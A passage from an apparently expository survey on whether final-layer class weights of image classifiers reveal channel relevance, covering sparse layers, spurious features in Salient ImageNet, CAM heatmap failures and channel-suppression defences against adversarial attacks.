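*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that the class harmed most by removing a channel is not always the one that activates the channel most. It also points out that removing channels from a trained network can show what that network depends on, but not whether it had to learn selective channels, since a network trained without them might have done just as well.

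### Replacing the dense layer with a sparse one

If the largest weights in a dense layer give an incomplete picture, one remedy is to use a sparse layer instead. This works well for the normally trained ResNet-50. Its sparse layer reaches 72.24% accuracy, 1.8 points below the dense layer, and still reaches 69.78% when it keeps only the top ten weights per class. Both layers use the same 2,048 channels, so the difference between them comes entirely from the weights. The remedy works less well for the adversarially trained network, whose sparse layer drops from 59.99% to 45.82% when it keeps only the top ten.

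Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparse layers are easier for people to understand. They fitted a sparse layer to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using an average of 39 channels per class and reaching 57.65% accuracy. For each of 100 classes, participants saw synthetic images that strongly excite five of the channels, along with the channels' weights on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions described these weights as the importance of each pattern, which is the common reading of a class weight. Without knowing the name of the class, participants chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for the class.

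With the sparse layer, participants chose correctly in 63.02% of 1,000 tasks, compared with 35.61% with the dense layer and 33.33% expected from guessing. Recognising the object can't fully explain their success with the sparse layer, because they still scored 57.33% when the correct photograph belonged to a different class. They scored 30.64% in that case with the dense layer.

The study's design favours the sparse layer in one respect. Participants saw five channels chosen at random from those whose weight was more than 5% of the largest. At most a few dozen channels pass that threshold in the sparse layer, but hundreds may pass it in a dense layer with 2,048 weights per class, so participants probably saw a much smaller part of what the dense layer computes. Having so many channels is a drawback of dense layers, because nobody can look through hundreds for each class, but it doesn't mean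 that the individual channels are harder to understand. The study also has no results for a normally trained network, so we can't tell whether adversarial training made the task easier.

A sparse layer also makes it easier to trace mistakes. For each image the same sparse classifier got wrong, Wong and colleagues looked for the channel with the largest class contrast in favour of the predicted class over the true one. They ranked channels by their effect on the choice between the two classes, not by weight. Setting the top channel to zero corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images. The figure should be read with some caution, because finding the channel requires knowing the right answer, and a small change can correct a prediction that is wrong by a narrow margin. Removing the same channel for every image would also make some correct predictions wrong.

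The main objection to refitting is that it explains a different classifier, which may behave differently even if its accuracy is similar. Two classifiers that are right on 74.03% and 72.24% of images must disagree on at least 1.8% of them and could in principle disagree on 54%. The true figure is surely much closer to 1.8%, since the two layers share their channels and training labels. But the classifiers can make the same prediction for different reasons. If the dense layer divides its weight evenly between ten correlated channels and the sparse layer keeps two of them, the other eight still affect the dense classifier, and an attacker can still exploit them.

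Wong and colleagues also suggest that the order in which channels enter the refitted model as the penalty weakens may indicate how useful each channel is in the original network. This has the same problem. The order depends on what each channel adds to those already in the sparse model, so a channel can enter late because a near-duplicate entered first, even if the original network relies on both equally.

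Findings from the sparse model can still apply to the original dense model. Wong and colleagues examined a version of the language model BERT trained to detect toxic comments without treating words for religious or other groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated such words as strong evidence against toxicity. When the researchers added "christianity" to toxic sentences that the sparse model had correctly identified, it reclassified 74.4% of them as harmless. The dense model classified 62.2% of the same altered sentences as harmless, so it had much the same fault, although its largest weights had not made this obvious.

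Whether a sparse layer is a good remedy thus depends on which classifier people use afterwards. If the sparse classifier replaces the original, its few weights describe the whole final step of the computation, although a negative weight may still belong to a suppressor channel. If the dense classifier stays in use, the sparse layer provides only hypotheses, which must be tested on the dense layer. Testing a hypothesis about channels takes little computation, because the pooled activations and the original weights give the exact effect of removing any channel.

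## What a relevant channel says about the image

Even if a channel contributes a lot to a class and removing it changes many predictions, these facts don't identify what it responds to in the image. To conclude that a network recognises living rooms by their sofas, one has to link the class to a channel, and then the channel to something visible in the photograph. The weights help only with the first step. They multiply the channel's average after the convolutional layers have processed the image, so they contain no information about what made the channel respond.

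Zhou and colleagues assumed the second step. When they derived class activation mapping, they wrote that they expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern, and from then on they treated the channel's map as a map of where that pattern is present. They based this on earlier studies and did not test it. The assumption has four parts, each of which has turned out to have problems: a channel responds to one pattern, one channel is enough to detect that pattern, the channel's average doesn't depend on where the pattern appears, and a response at one place on the grid comes from the matching place in the image.

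### Matching channels to concepts

A layer usually has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise in photographs, so at least some concepts must be spread over several channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how common this is using BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. For each concept, they compared the best single channel in a layer with a weighted combination of all the layer's channels on two tasks. The first was to decide from the pooled activations whether the concept was anywhere in the image, which is the same kind of calculation a final linear layer performs. The second was to mark the concept's pixels.

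In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 88.1% of concepts on the first task and 75.7% on the second. The exceptions are weak evidence for single channels. Of the 133 concepts where the combination did worse on the first task, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, so the combination had probably overfitted. For most kinds of concept, accuracy on the first task levelled off at about 50 of the layer's 256 channels, although about 15 were enough for scenes. Combinations also did better on average in GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, which feeds into average pooling.

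Individual channels also responded to several concepts. One AlexNet channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. This could count as a single pattern, the torso of a farm animal, but someone who saw only the sheep pictures would mislabel the channel.

Fong and Vedaldi also found some support for reading weights. On the pixel task, channels with larger positive weights in the combination tended to be better at marking the concept on their own, and this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. But they had first set the strongest 0.5% of each channel's responses to one and the rest to zero. This put all the channels on the same scale, which an ordinary final layer doesn't do.

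Their results are more damaging to the usual way of naming channels by looking at the few images that excite them most. In many images, the best single channel for dogs failed to mark any part of the dog, often because its response never reached the threshold. They also cite an earlier finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues that the top images for random mixtures of channels look coherent too. Zhou and colleagues' pictures of sofa and fireplace detectors are therefore weaker evidence that channels specialise than they seem. The ablation experiments are better evidence, because removing a single channel hurt the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture did.

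### Position after pooling

Position can survive pooling, even though pooling discards the layout of each map, because different channels can respond to different parts of the image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) showed this by training a modified ResNet-18 to identify which cell of an otherwise black grid contained a CIFAR-10 photograph. The network had one final channel per cell and no linear layer, so its outputs were the channel averages. It identified the cell correctly every time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7.

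Islam and colleagues then trained a network that randomly shuffled its channels between the pooling and a linear layer. Its accuracy at locating the photograph was 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% on the three grids. Shuffling had less effect on recognising what the photograph showed, where accuracy on the largest grid fell from 82.1% to 69.9%. They concluded that position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while content does not.

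The conclusion about content doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers. A network trained with shuffled channels can learn to encode the class in a property that shuffling doesn't change, such as the overall level of activation. In an ordinary classifier, each weight belongs to a particular channel, so shuffling the channels after training would pair them with the wrong weights.

The better evidence of how much position matters in a network trained to recognise objects is how often its prediction changes when the image shifts, since a network trained to report positions can't show this. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 made the same prediction after a random shift of up to 8 pixels in each direction only 70.1% of the time. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since 8 pixels is a quarter of the image's width and a shift can cut off part of the object. But when Islam and colleagues trained the network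 to produce similar pooled activations for two crops of the same image, consistency rose to 85.6% and accuracy stayed at 72.6%. On ImageNet, the same training raised consistency only from 89.5% to 90.2%. So a channel's pooled activation can depend on where an object is as well as what it is, and a positive class weight may partly reflect where photographers tend to place the object.

### Why adversarially trained networks are easier to visualise

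Another way to find what excites a channel is to change an image step by step until the channel responds strongly. In a normally trained network, the result tends to look like noise, because many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a strong response, as they do in adversarial examples.

Adversarially trained networks give much clearer pictures. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that these networks' features can be visualised directly and that their representations are approximately invertible, so an image can be roughly recovered from its activations. This is probably because adversarial training penalises strong reactions to small changes, so that a change has to be large enough to see before it strongly excites a channel. However, the penalty applies to the loss rather than to individual channels, so a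 channel could stay sensitive to small changes if its effects on the class scores cancelled out.

This is probably why Wong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network when they asked people to match synthetic images of channels to photographs. Synthetic images can also clarify ambiguous heatmaps. Singla and Feizi show a channel whose heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. When they changed the image to increase the channel's activation, the wires became more prominent.

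### Labelling channels in Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi used such visualisations to find out how often a classifier's most important channels respond to something other than the object. They called a feature core if it is always part of the object and spurious if it only tends to appear with it, as fingers do in photographs of band-aids.

Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained to resist image changes of up to 3 in Euclidean distance, and took the five channels with the largest average contribution to each of 232 ImageNet classes. The classes included those on which several networks were most and least accurate. For each of the 1,160 pairs of class and channel, five crowd workers looked at the five images that activated the channel most among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps, versions of the images altered to activate the channel further, and a description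 of the class with three example photographs. The workers decided whether the channel responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled the channel spurious for that class.

They labelled 160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one spurious channel. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five channels were spurious. Spurious channels were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the top, so they would probably have found more by looking beyond five channels.

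Because five images are a small basis for a label, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activated each channel most, about 5% of the class's training images. They asked workers to compare the five strongest of these with the five weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, or 95%, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing. This test didn't cover the core channels.

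*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and checked a larger share of the images. Its figures include the original pairs.

| | Original study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and channel | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 (14%) | 630 (13%) |
| Classes with a spurious channel | 93 (40%) | 357 (36%) |
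| Classes with five spurious channels | 3 | 15 |
| Images covered by the check | top 65 | top 260 |
| Spurious pairs that passed | 95% | 87% |
| Core pairs that passed | not tested | 96% |

The two checks had different designs, but the lower pass rate for spurious pairs suggests that the labels become less reliable further down the ranking. Neither check covered the remaining 80% of a class's images. This matters because the importance score is an average over all the images the network assigns to the class, while the label describes only those with the strongest responses. A channel might respond strongly to water in a few dozen photographs of otters, but most of its average contribution could come from moderate responses to fur in the rest.

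The extended study also illustrates why channels need a separate label for each class: the same visual content can be core for one class and spurious for another. One channel, which probably responds to mountains, is core for the classes volcano and valley but spurious for marmot, ski and Alpine ibex.

### From a robust network to normally trained ones

All these labels describe channels in one adversarially trained network, but Singla and Feizi wanted to learn about the more accurate, normally trained networks that people mostly use. Channel 595 of one network doesn't correspond to channel 595 of another, so the labels and importance ranking can't transfer directly. Singla and Feizi could still use the images and heatmaps. They used the adversarially trained network's heatmaps as masks, added noise to the marked regions, and measured how much accuracy normally trained networks lost.

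A normally trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The total amount of noise varied with the size of the region, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the average amounts similar. Over all the classes, however, four normally trained networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

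This is direct evidence that normally trained networks are sensitive to many of the same regions. It doesn't show which of their channels respond to those regions, or that these channels have large class weights.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used the robust network's spurious channels, without any noise, to rank the images within each class, for example from otters in water to otters on land. They then compared the accuracy of 89 other networks at the two ends of each ranking. All 89 did worse overall on images without the usual cues, and the classes with large gaps tended to be the same across networks. Wang and colleagues infer that these biases depend much more on the training data than on the training method, which would explain why cues found in one network transfer so well to others.

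Researchers have not settled whether adversarial training makes a network depend more or less on such cues. Singla and colleagues found that it made ResNets more sensitive to spurious regions, whereas Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were the least biased of those they tested. The first result comes from adding noise and the second from unaltered photographs, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they mean that the importance ranking from a robust network is a poor guide to how strongly a normally trained network relies on a cue, even if both use it.

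### Principal components instead of single channels

If several channels share a pattern, a ranking of single channels divides its effect between them and may miss it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked instead for groups of channels whose contributions vary together within a class. Write $\psi_{ck} = w_{ck}F_k$ for the contribution of channel $k$ to class $c$, and $\bar\psi_{ck}$ for its average over the training images of that class. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length one, starting with the direction along which the contributions vary most. Component $l$ then adds

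$$\alpha_{cl} = \Big(\sum_k v_{lk}\Big)\sum_k v_{lk}\,(\psi_{ck} - \bar\psi_{ck})$$

to the logit. Over all components, these amounts add up to the difference between the image's logit and the average logit for the class. They are thus another exact way of dividing up the baseline-adjusted contributions, with the class's own images as the reference set. Rescaling a channel doesn't affect them, because it doesn't affect the contributions.

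Suppose two channels both respond to water, and each contributes 0.5 more than usual on one image. The direction that weights them equally is about (0.71, 0.71). Weighting the two extra contributions by these entries and adding them gives 0.71. Multiplying that by the sum of the entries, 1.41, gives 1.0, so this one component receives the full increase. A ranking by channel would list two separate effects of 0.5, and either could fall outside the top five.

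Neuhaus and colleagues applied this to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and, starting from a plain grey image, generated a picture that maximised each one. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher inspected these for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

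Their standard is stricter than Singla and Feizi's. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class on its own, and they object that adding noise to a region can't establish this. They instead collected real photographs that show the feature without the object. Four ImageNet networks classified photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", sometimes even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, were on the feeder. Of the three studies, this one gives the most convincing evidence that cues found in a robust network also matter in other networks, because its test uses neither noise nor masks.

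A better way to find the matching part of another network is to take each spurious component and find the direction in the other network's contributions that varies most closely with the component over the same training images. Subtracting the positive part of that direction from the logit made the other networks less dependent on the spurious feature, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

Components don't match patterns one to one either. For hummingbirds, one component corresponds to training images where the feeder is visible and another to images that show part of it. Principal components also have to be perpendicular to each other, and there is no reason to expect that of the patterns in photographs.

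### From the feature map back to the image

The heatmaps in these studies rely on the last part of Zhou and colleagues' assumption, that a response at one position on the last feature map comes from the matching place in the image. Class activation mapping divides the logit exactly among those positions. The heatmap then stretches the feature map's grid over the image, so each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. But a cell's value has passed through many convolutions, each drawing on neighbouring positions, so it can depend on pixels far outside that square.

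Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which some pixels are known not to matter. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature map had 14 rows, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. They traced the convolutions back to the image and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% when those weights were not set to zero.

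They then made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part, half by joining photographs and half with an image generator. They scored each heatmap by dividing the Euclidean norm of its blocked part by that of the whole. A correct heatmap would score 0% and a uniform one about 49%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Five related methods scored between 18% and 33%, and a sixth, EigenCAM, scored over 50%.

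Grad-CAM fails here for the reason Draelos and Carin gave. It uses a single coefficient per channel, so a channel that is useful in the top rows also lights up in the blocked rows. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) repeats this criticism but summarises the same experiments, so it adds no independent evidence.

The criticism doesn't apply to the final layer of a ResNet, where average pooling gives every position the same weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM tends to highlight blocked areas in a randomly initialised network with a single linear layer. They note that single linear layers have been common since ResNets, but their proof concerns a layer with separate weights for each position, which a ResNet doesn't have.

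A less prominent result in the same paper is more relevant to ResNets. HiResCAM, which treats each position separately, scored a perfect 0%, but its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image had no influence on the output. The other 37% could still affect the prediction because the convolutions carried information from those pixels into the rows above. HiResCAM divided the score correctly at the feature map, and the error came from stretching that map over the image. Class activation maps of a ResNet are stretched in the same way, so a dark area in one doesn't prove that those pixels had no influence on the output.

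One response to these difficulties is to design a network with less to interpret. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026), each class has its own fixed group of final channels, about six for datasets with 100 classes, and the class score is the average of those channels over all positions. The final layer therefore has no learned weights. Averaging a class's maps gives exactly its Grad-CAM heatmap, because every channel in the group has the same coefficient and all other channels have zero. This design largely returns to that of Network in Network, which had one map per class.

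The loss in accuracy appears to be small. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network reached 81.78% accuracy, compared with 77.50% for the same network with an ordinary linear layer and 83.44% for a ResNet-18 with a standard training procedure. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly less accurate than the version with a linear layer (93.13% against 93.80%). Farvardin and Chapman acknowledge that their maps can't show evidence against a class, since no channel can have a negative weight.

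The design determines which channels belong to which class, but not what those channels respond to. A channel assigned to "otter" could respond to water, for example.

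## Channel activations under attack in normally and adversarially trained networks

A channel that responds to water is misleading for "otter" mainly in photographs that contain water. But an attacker can make a channel respond to changes that people can hardly see. The class weights stay the same during an attack, so attacks are a hard test of using those weights as fixed measures of relevance. In February 2021, Yan and colleagues used the weights to explain how attacks succeed and how adversarial training counters them, then built a defence on that explanation.

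### Activation profiles

Yan and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one on unaltered images and one on images attacked with ten steps of PGD within the usual bound of 8/255. They ran a 20-step attack on the test images and compared the 512 pooled activations before and after the attack. The normally trained network classified none of the attacked images correctly, while the adversarially trained network classified 46.6% of them correctly.

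They drew a profile of each class in three steps:

- Sort the channels from the largest class weight to the smallest.
- Average each channel's pooled activation over all test images of the class, and divide these averages by the largest one.
- Count how often each channel is active, meaning that its activation exceeds 1% of the largest activation of any channel.

In the normally trained network, clean images mostly activated channels with large positive weights, while attacked images tended to amplify channels with large negative weights. In the adversarially trained network, activations for clean and attacked images were much more similar, but about 150 channels between positions 350 and 512 still responded far more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. Yan and colleagues concluded that this over-activation lowers the true class's score, and asked whether suppressing these channels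 would make the network more robust.

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, had already found a similar pattern without sorting the channels by weight. In normally trained networks, attacks raised the activations overall and spread them more evenly over the channels. Adversarial training removed the overall rise, but attacks still activated many channels that clean images rarely use. Bai and colleagues saw the same leftover activity in an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs, although with a bound twice as large. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on one network or one way of ordering the channels. (*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) restates the findings of Yan and colleagues almost word for word, so it is not a replication.)

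The profiles can mislead if the clean and attacked averages are scaled separately, and Yan and colleagues don't say whether they are. With separate scales, a channel can seem to rise because another one fell. In the toy classifier, the cat image has pooled activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2 for channels A, B and C, which become 0.33, 1 and 0.13 after division by the largest. If an attack halves channel B and leaves the others alone, the scaled values of A and C double to 0.67 and 0.27.

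The activation frequency has a different weakness. It counts a response at 2% of the maximum the same as the maximum. Bai and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 5% and found the same general pattern with each. They also warn that the threshold depends on the largest activation, so frequencies can be compared between clean and attacked images in one network but not between networks.

### What an attack has to do

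Part of the finding is arithmetic. An attack changes the image but not the weights, so if it changes the pooled activation of channel $k$ by $\Delta F_k$, the logit of class $c$ changes by exactly

$$\Delta S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\Delta F_k.$$

For a rival class $d$ to overtake $c$, the changes must use up the whole lead of $c$:

$$\sum_k (w_{ck} - w_{dk})\,\Delta F_k < -(S_c - S_d)$$

Every attack that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one satisfies this inequality for some rival class. The normally trained network failed on every attacked image, so we can tell without any profile that the activations moved, on balance, in favour of other classes.

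Which channels an attack changes, and in which direction, is an empirical question. In the table, one attack on the toy cat image switches off channel B, and another raises the activation of channel C.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| First attack | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Second attack | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

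Both attacks produce the same logits, but only the second over-activates a channel with a negative weight for cat. The inequality allows either attack, so only an experiment can show that real attacks raise negatively relevant channels. The ReLU may be one reason they do. No channel can fall below zero, so switching off B can lower the cat logit by at most 1.5, B's contribution, whereas the ReLU puts no upper limit on C's activation.

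Yan and colleagues did not measure how much the 150 over-activated channels contribute to the fall in the logit. They plotted the activations and the weights separately, but a large rise in a channel's activation barely changes the logit if the channel's weight is close to zero. Multiplying each channel's change in activation by its weight and adding up the products for these 150 channels would have given their exact share of the fall.

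Adding the same amount to a channel's weights for every class doesn't change the softmax output, so the sign of a weight means little until training removes this shift. The weight decay used here should largely have removed it, leaving each channel's weights summing to about zero over the ten classes. A channel that is negatively relevant to cat must then be positively relevant to at least one other class. Channel C, for example, has a weight of −0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. An attack on a cat image may therefore raise the negatively relevant channels because doing so increases the score for dog. Sorting the attacked images by the class the network assigned to them would test this, but the published profiles average over all of them.

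### What the weights still describe

The class weight is still the exact gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's activation when the image has been attacked. Raising channel C by one lowers the cat logit by 0.5, whether or not an attacker has already raised the channel by three.

After an attack, however, the class's usual contributions no longer describe the image. Suppose the clean cat image is typical of cats, so that channels A, B and C usually contribute 1.0, 1.5 and −0.1 to the cat logit. After the first attack, they contribute 1.0, 0 and −0.1. After the second, they contribute 1.0, 1.5 and −1.6. An importance score averaged over the class, such as the one Singla and Feizi used, still ranks B first for cat after either attack, even though B contributes nothing after the first and C has the largest effect after the second.

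Recalculating the contributions for the attacked image solves this problem, but they can still mislead about what the image contains. After the second attack, channel C contributes 1.6 to the dog logit, more than any other channel. This correctly explains why the network outputs "dog", but it doesn't show that the image contains whatever C normally detects. The attack hasn't changed C's weight for the dog class, but C's activation is no longer a reliable sign of what is in the image. An attack can also separately change channels that rise and fall together in ordinary photographs, so correlations measured on clean images don't guard against this error.

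### Automobiles and cats

Under the 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 69.0% of automobiles but only 25.5% of deer and 16.7% of cats. Yan and colleagues noticed that for automobiles, the channels with the largest weights also tended to respond most strongly, whereas for cats, the strongest responses came from channels between positions 26 and 125. They suspected that aligning activations with weights would make a class more robust.

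For fixed sets of weights and activations, a class's logit is highest when both have the same order. In the toy classifier, channel A has the largest cat weight, but channel B has the strongest activation. Swapping their activations puts the activations in the same order as the cat weights and raises the cat logit from 2.4 to 3.4. But it also raises the dog logit from −0.4 to 2.6, because A has the same weight for both classes. Cat's lead over dog falls from 2.8 to 0.8, which makes the image easier to attack. A large lead therefore depends on strong activations in the channels where the class's weights most exceed those of its rivals, and a profile sorted by the weights of one class can't show whether the activations follow this pattern.

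Cats may be harder to classify because CIFAR-10 also contains dogs. Features that the two animals share would respond strongly to cats but do little to separate them from dogs. The mismatch is also moderate, since positions 26 to 125 are still in the top quarter of the 512 channels.

The attacked profiles also leave cause and effect unclear. About five in six of the attacked cat images in the average are misclassified, compared with fewer than one in three of the automobile images. Misclassified images should have activations that fit the true class poorly, so the poor fit could be a result of low robustness as well as a cause of it. Two classes are too few to establish a relationship, particularly since class averages and weights tend to align late in training anyway, as part of neural collapse. A better test would compare alignment and robustness across all ten classes, using only clean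 images.

### Suppressing channels during training

Both groups based a defence on their observations. Bai and colleagues' method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), attaches an auxiliary classifier to a layer. This classifier averages each channel and applies one linear layer with its own class weights. CAS then multiplies each channel in the main network by its auxiliary weight for one class, which is the true class during training and the auxiliary classifier's prediction afterwards. CAS thus builds the common reading of class weights, as measures of channel relevance, into the network.

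The method of Yan and colleagues, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), is more elaborate:

1. CIFS computes each channel's relevance $g_k$ as defined earlier, using the two highest logits of its auxiliary classifier, or probe.
2. A function turns each relevance into a multiplier $m_k$ that is never negative.
3. CIFS multiplies each channel by its $m_k$ and passes the result to the rest of the network.

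Yan and colleagues tried three functions for the second step:

$$\text{sigmoid: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-10g_k}} \qquad \text{softplus: } \frac{\log(1+e^{5g_k})}{5} \qquad \text{softmax: } \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

The sigmoid works almost like a switch, giving a multiplier of 0.95 for a relevance of 0.3 and 0.05 for a relevance of −0.3. Using it tests whether suppressing negatively relevant channels helps. The softplus gives 0.34 and 0.04 for the same relevances and keeps growing with relevance, so it also favours the most relevant channels. The softmax does this too, but the two relevances determine only the ratio of its multipliers, which is just 1.8 here. It suppresses channels strongly only if the probe learns relevances that are far apart.

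Under the 20-step attack, accuracy was 46.64% without a mask, 49.87% with the sigmoid mask, 50.38% with the softplus mask and 51.23% with the softmax mask. The softmax mask raised accuracy on attacked cat images from 16.7% to 22.3%. With 100 attack steps, the plain network reached 44.72%, CAS 43.22% and CIFS 48.70%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 84.56% to 83.86%.

### When the mask follows the wrong class

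CIFS uses two logits because an attack can corrupt the relevance scores. After the second attack, for example, the toy classifier wrongly predicts dog by 1.1 to 0.9. A mask based on this prediction switches off channel B, which has a negative weight for dog and provides the best evidence for cat. The logits become 2.6 for dog and −0.6 for cat, so the mask makes the classifier more confident in its mistake.

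When Yan and colleagues used only the top logit in their experiments, every attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network, and accuracy was 47.24%. The true class was among the plain network's top two for 71.71% of attacked images, so using a second logit often brings the true class back into the calculation. Accuracy was 51.23% with two logits and 49.91% with three.

This design also makes CIFS hard to evaluate. In the last block, the probe is a single linear layer, so the relevance scores depend only on which two classes the probe ranks highest. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so the block can apply only 45 masks. The mask changes abruptly when the pair changes, and the gradient of the final loss carries no information about how an attacker could cause that change.

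CAS has the same weakness, since it uses the predicted class to choose one column of weights. When Yan and colleagues aimed a 100-step attack only at the final output, CAS classified 88.24% of attacked images correctly, compared with 86.73% of unaltered images, so the attack wasn't working. The same attack lowered accuracy to 43.22% when aimed at one of the auxiliary classifiers instead. Yan and colleagues therefore tried several mixtures of the two targets against both defences and reported the worst result for each, which is a stricter test than the one Bai and colleagues had used.

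### Does better robustness support the reading?

Even a real gain would directly support only the training method, because training with a mask changes the whole network, including the class weights. With the softplus and softmax functions, most channels ended up with weights close to zero and weak activations, so the final layer relied on a few strong channels. The gain wouldn't show whether the 150 over-activated channels caused the original network's mistakes, because the new network no longer has those channels in the same form.

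A direct test would use the original network without further training. One could store its pooled activations for clean and attacked images, reset the 150 channels in the attacked images to their clean values, and count how many predictions become correct again. As a control, one could also train a network with equally sparse masks that choose channels at random. Yan and colleagues report neither experiment, and they acknowledge that they can explain only intuitively why adjusting the channels helps.

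Bai and colleagues trained a control network with the auxiliary classifier but without multiplying the channels by its weights. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 44.20%, compared with 46.50% for plain adversarial training and 48.88% for the full method. The multiplication therefore helps, at least against that attack, but the control doesn't show whether the weights pick out the right channels.

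Three results in the appendix to the CIFS paper count against the reading as an explanation of the gain:

- **The position of the mask.** After the last block alone, where a single class weight describes each channel, the mask raised accuracy under the 100-step attack only from 44.72% to 45.95%. Masks after both of the last two blocks gave 48.74%. Most of the gain thus depends on also masking a layer whose channels have no class weights.
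- **The moment of testing.** Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training as they overfit. Comparing each network at its best point instead of at the end shrinks the gain to almost nothing, from 49.47% to 49.76%. For a wider network, CIFS was worse at the best point (52.03% against 54.17%).
- **The form of adversarial training.** TRADES is a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Adding CIFS to it lowered accuracy under the 100-step attack from 48.83% to 43.65%.

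The second result suggests that CIFS mainly prevents overfitting, perhaps because it leaves the network with fewer useful channels and so less capacity. Yan and colleagues also propose this. Keeping the best version of a plain network gives most of the same benefit without relevance scores.

### Independent tests

PGD can overestimate robustness when a defence hides useful gradients, so AutoAttack gives a better comparison. Yan and colleagues ran two of its component attacks, one that uses gradients and one that does not, on 2,000 test images. Under attack, CIFS classified 46.20% of the images correctly and the plain network 44.00%, a difference of 44 images.

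Two other groups later trained the same kinds of network while testing their own methods. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested FSR in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, and Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested A3 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. The table gives each group's AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

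| Tested by | Plain | CAS | CIFS | FSR | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 41.90 | 44.74 | | | |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 | | |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11 | 44.23 | 43.94 | 46.41 | |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28 | 43.40 | 43.65 | 45.92 | 47.28 |

In every row, the group that ran the test reported the best score for its own method. CIFS beat the plain network only in tests run by the group that proposed it. Both later groups found that it helped against PGD but not against AutoAttack, and that it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four to five points.

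The differences for this network are less than a percentage point and could be noise. But Gonçalves and colleagues also tested a wider network, two other datasets and two other forms of adversarial training, and both CAS and CIFS scored below the plain network under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations. These results may somewhat understate how well CAS and CIFS work, because competitors have little reason to tune older methods carefully. Even so, two groups found no benefit under AutoAttack, and the original gain is too fragile to count as evidence that class weights identify the channels responsible for a network's mistakes.

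### Information in suppressed activations

Kim and colleagues object to suppression for a different reason. They argue that activations that mislead the network under attack still contain information about the true class, which is wasted if they are switched off. In the toy example, switching off channel B because it counted against dog wasted such information.

FSR works on individual positions within each channel instead of whole channels. A learned mask splits the responses into a robust and a non-robust part. Training pushes the robust part to predict the true class and the non-robust part to predict the most likely wrong class. A small convolutional network then adjusts the non-robust part so that it also predicts the true class as well as possible. Finally, FSR adds the two parts.

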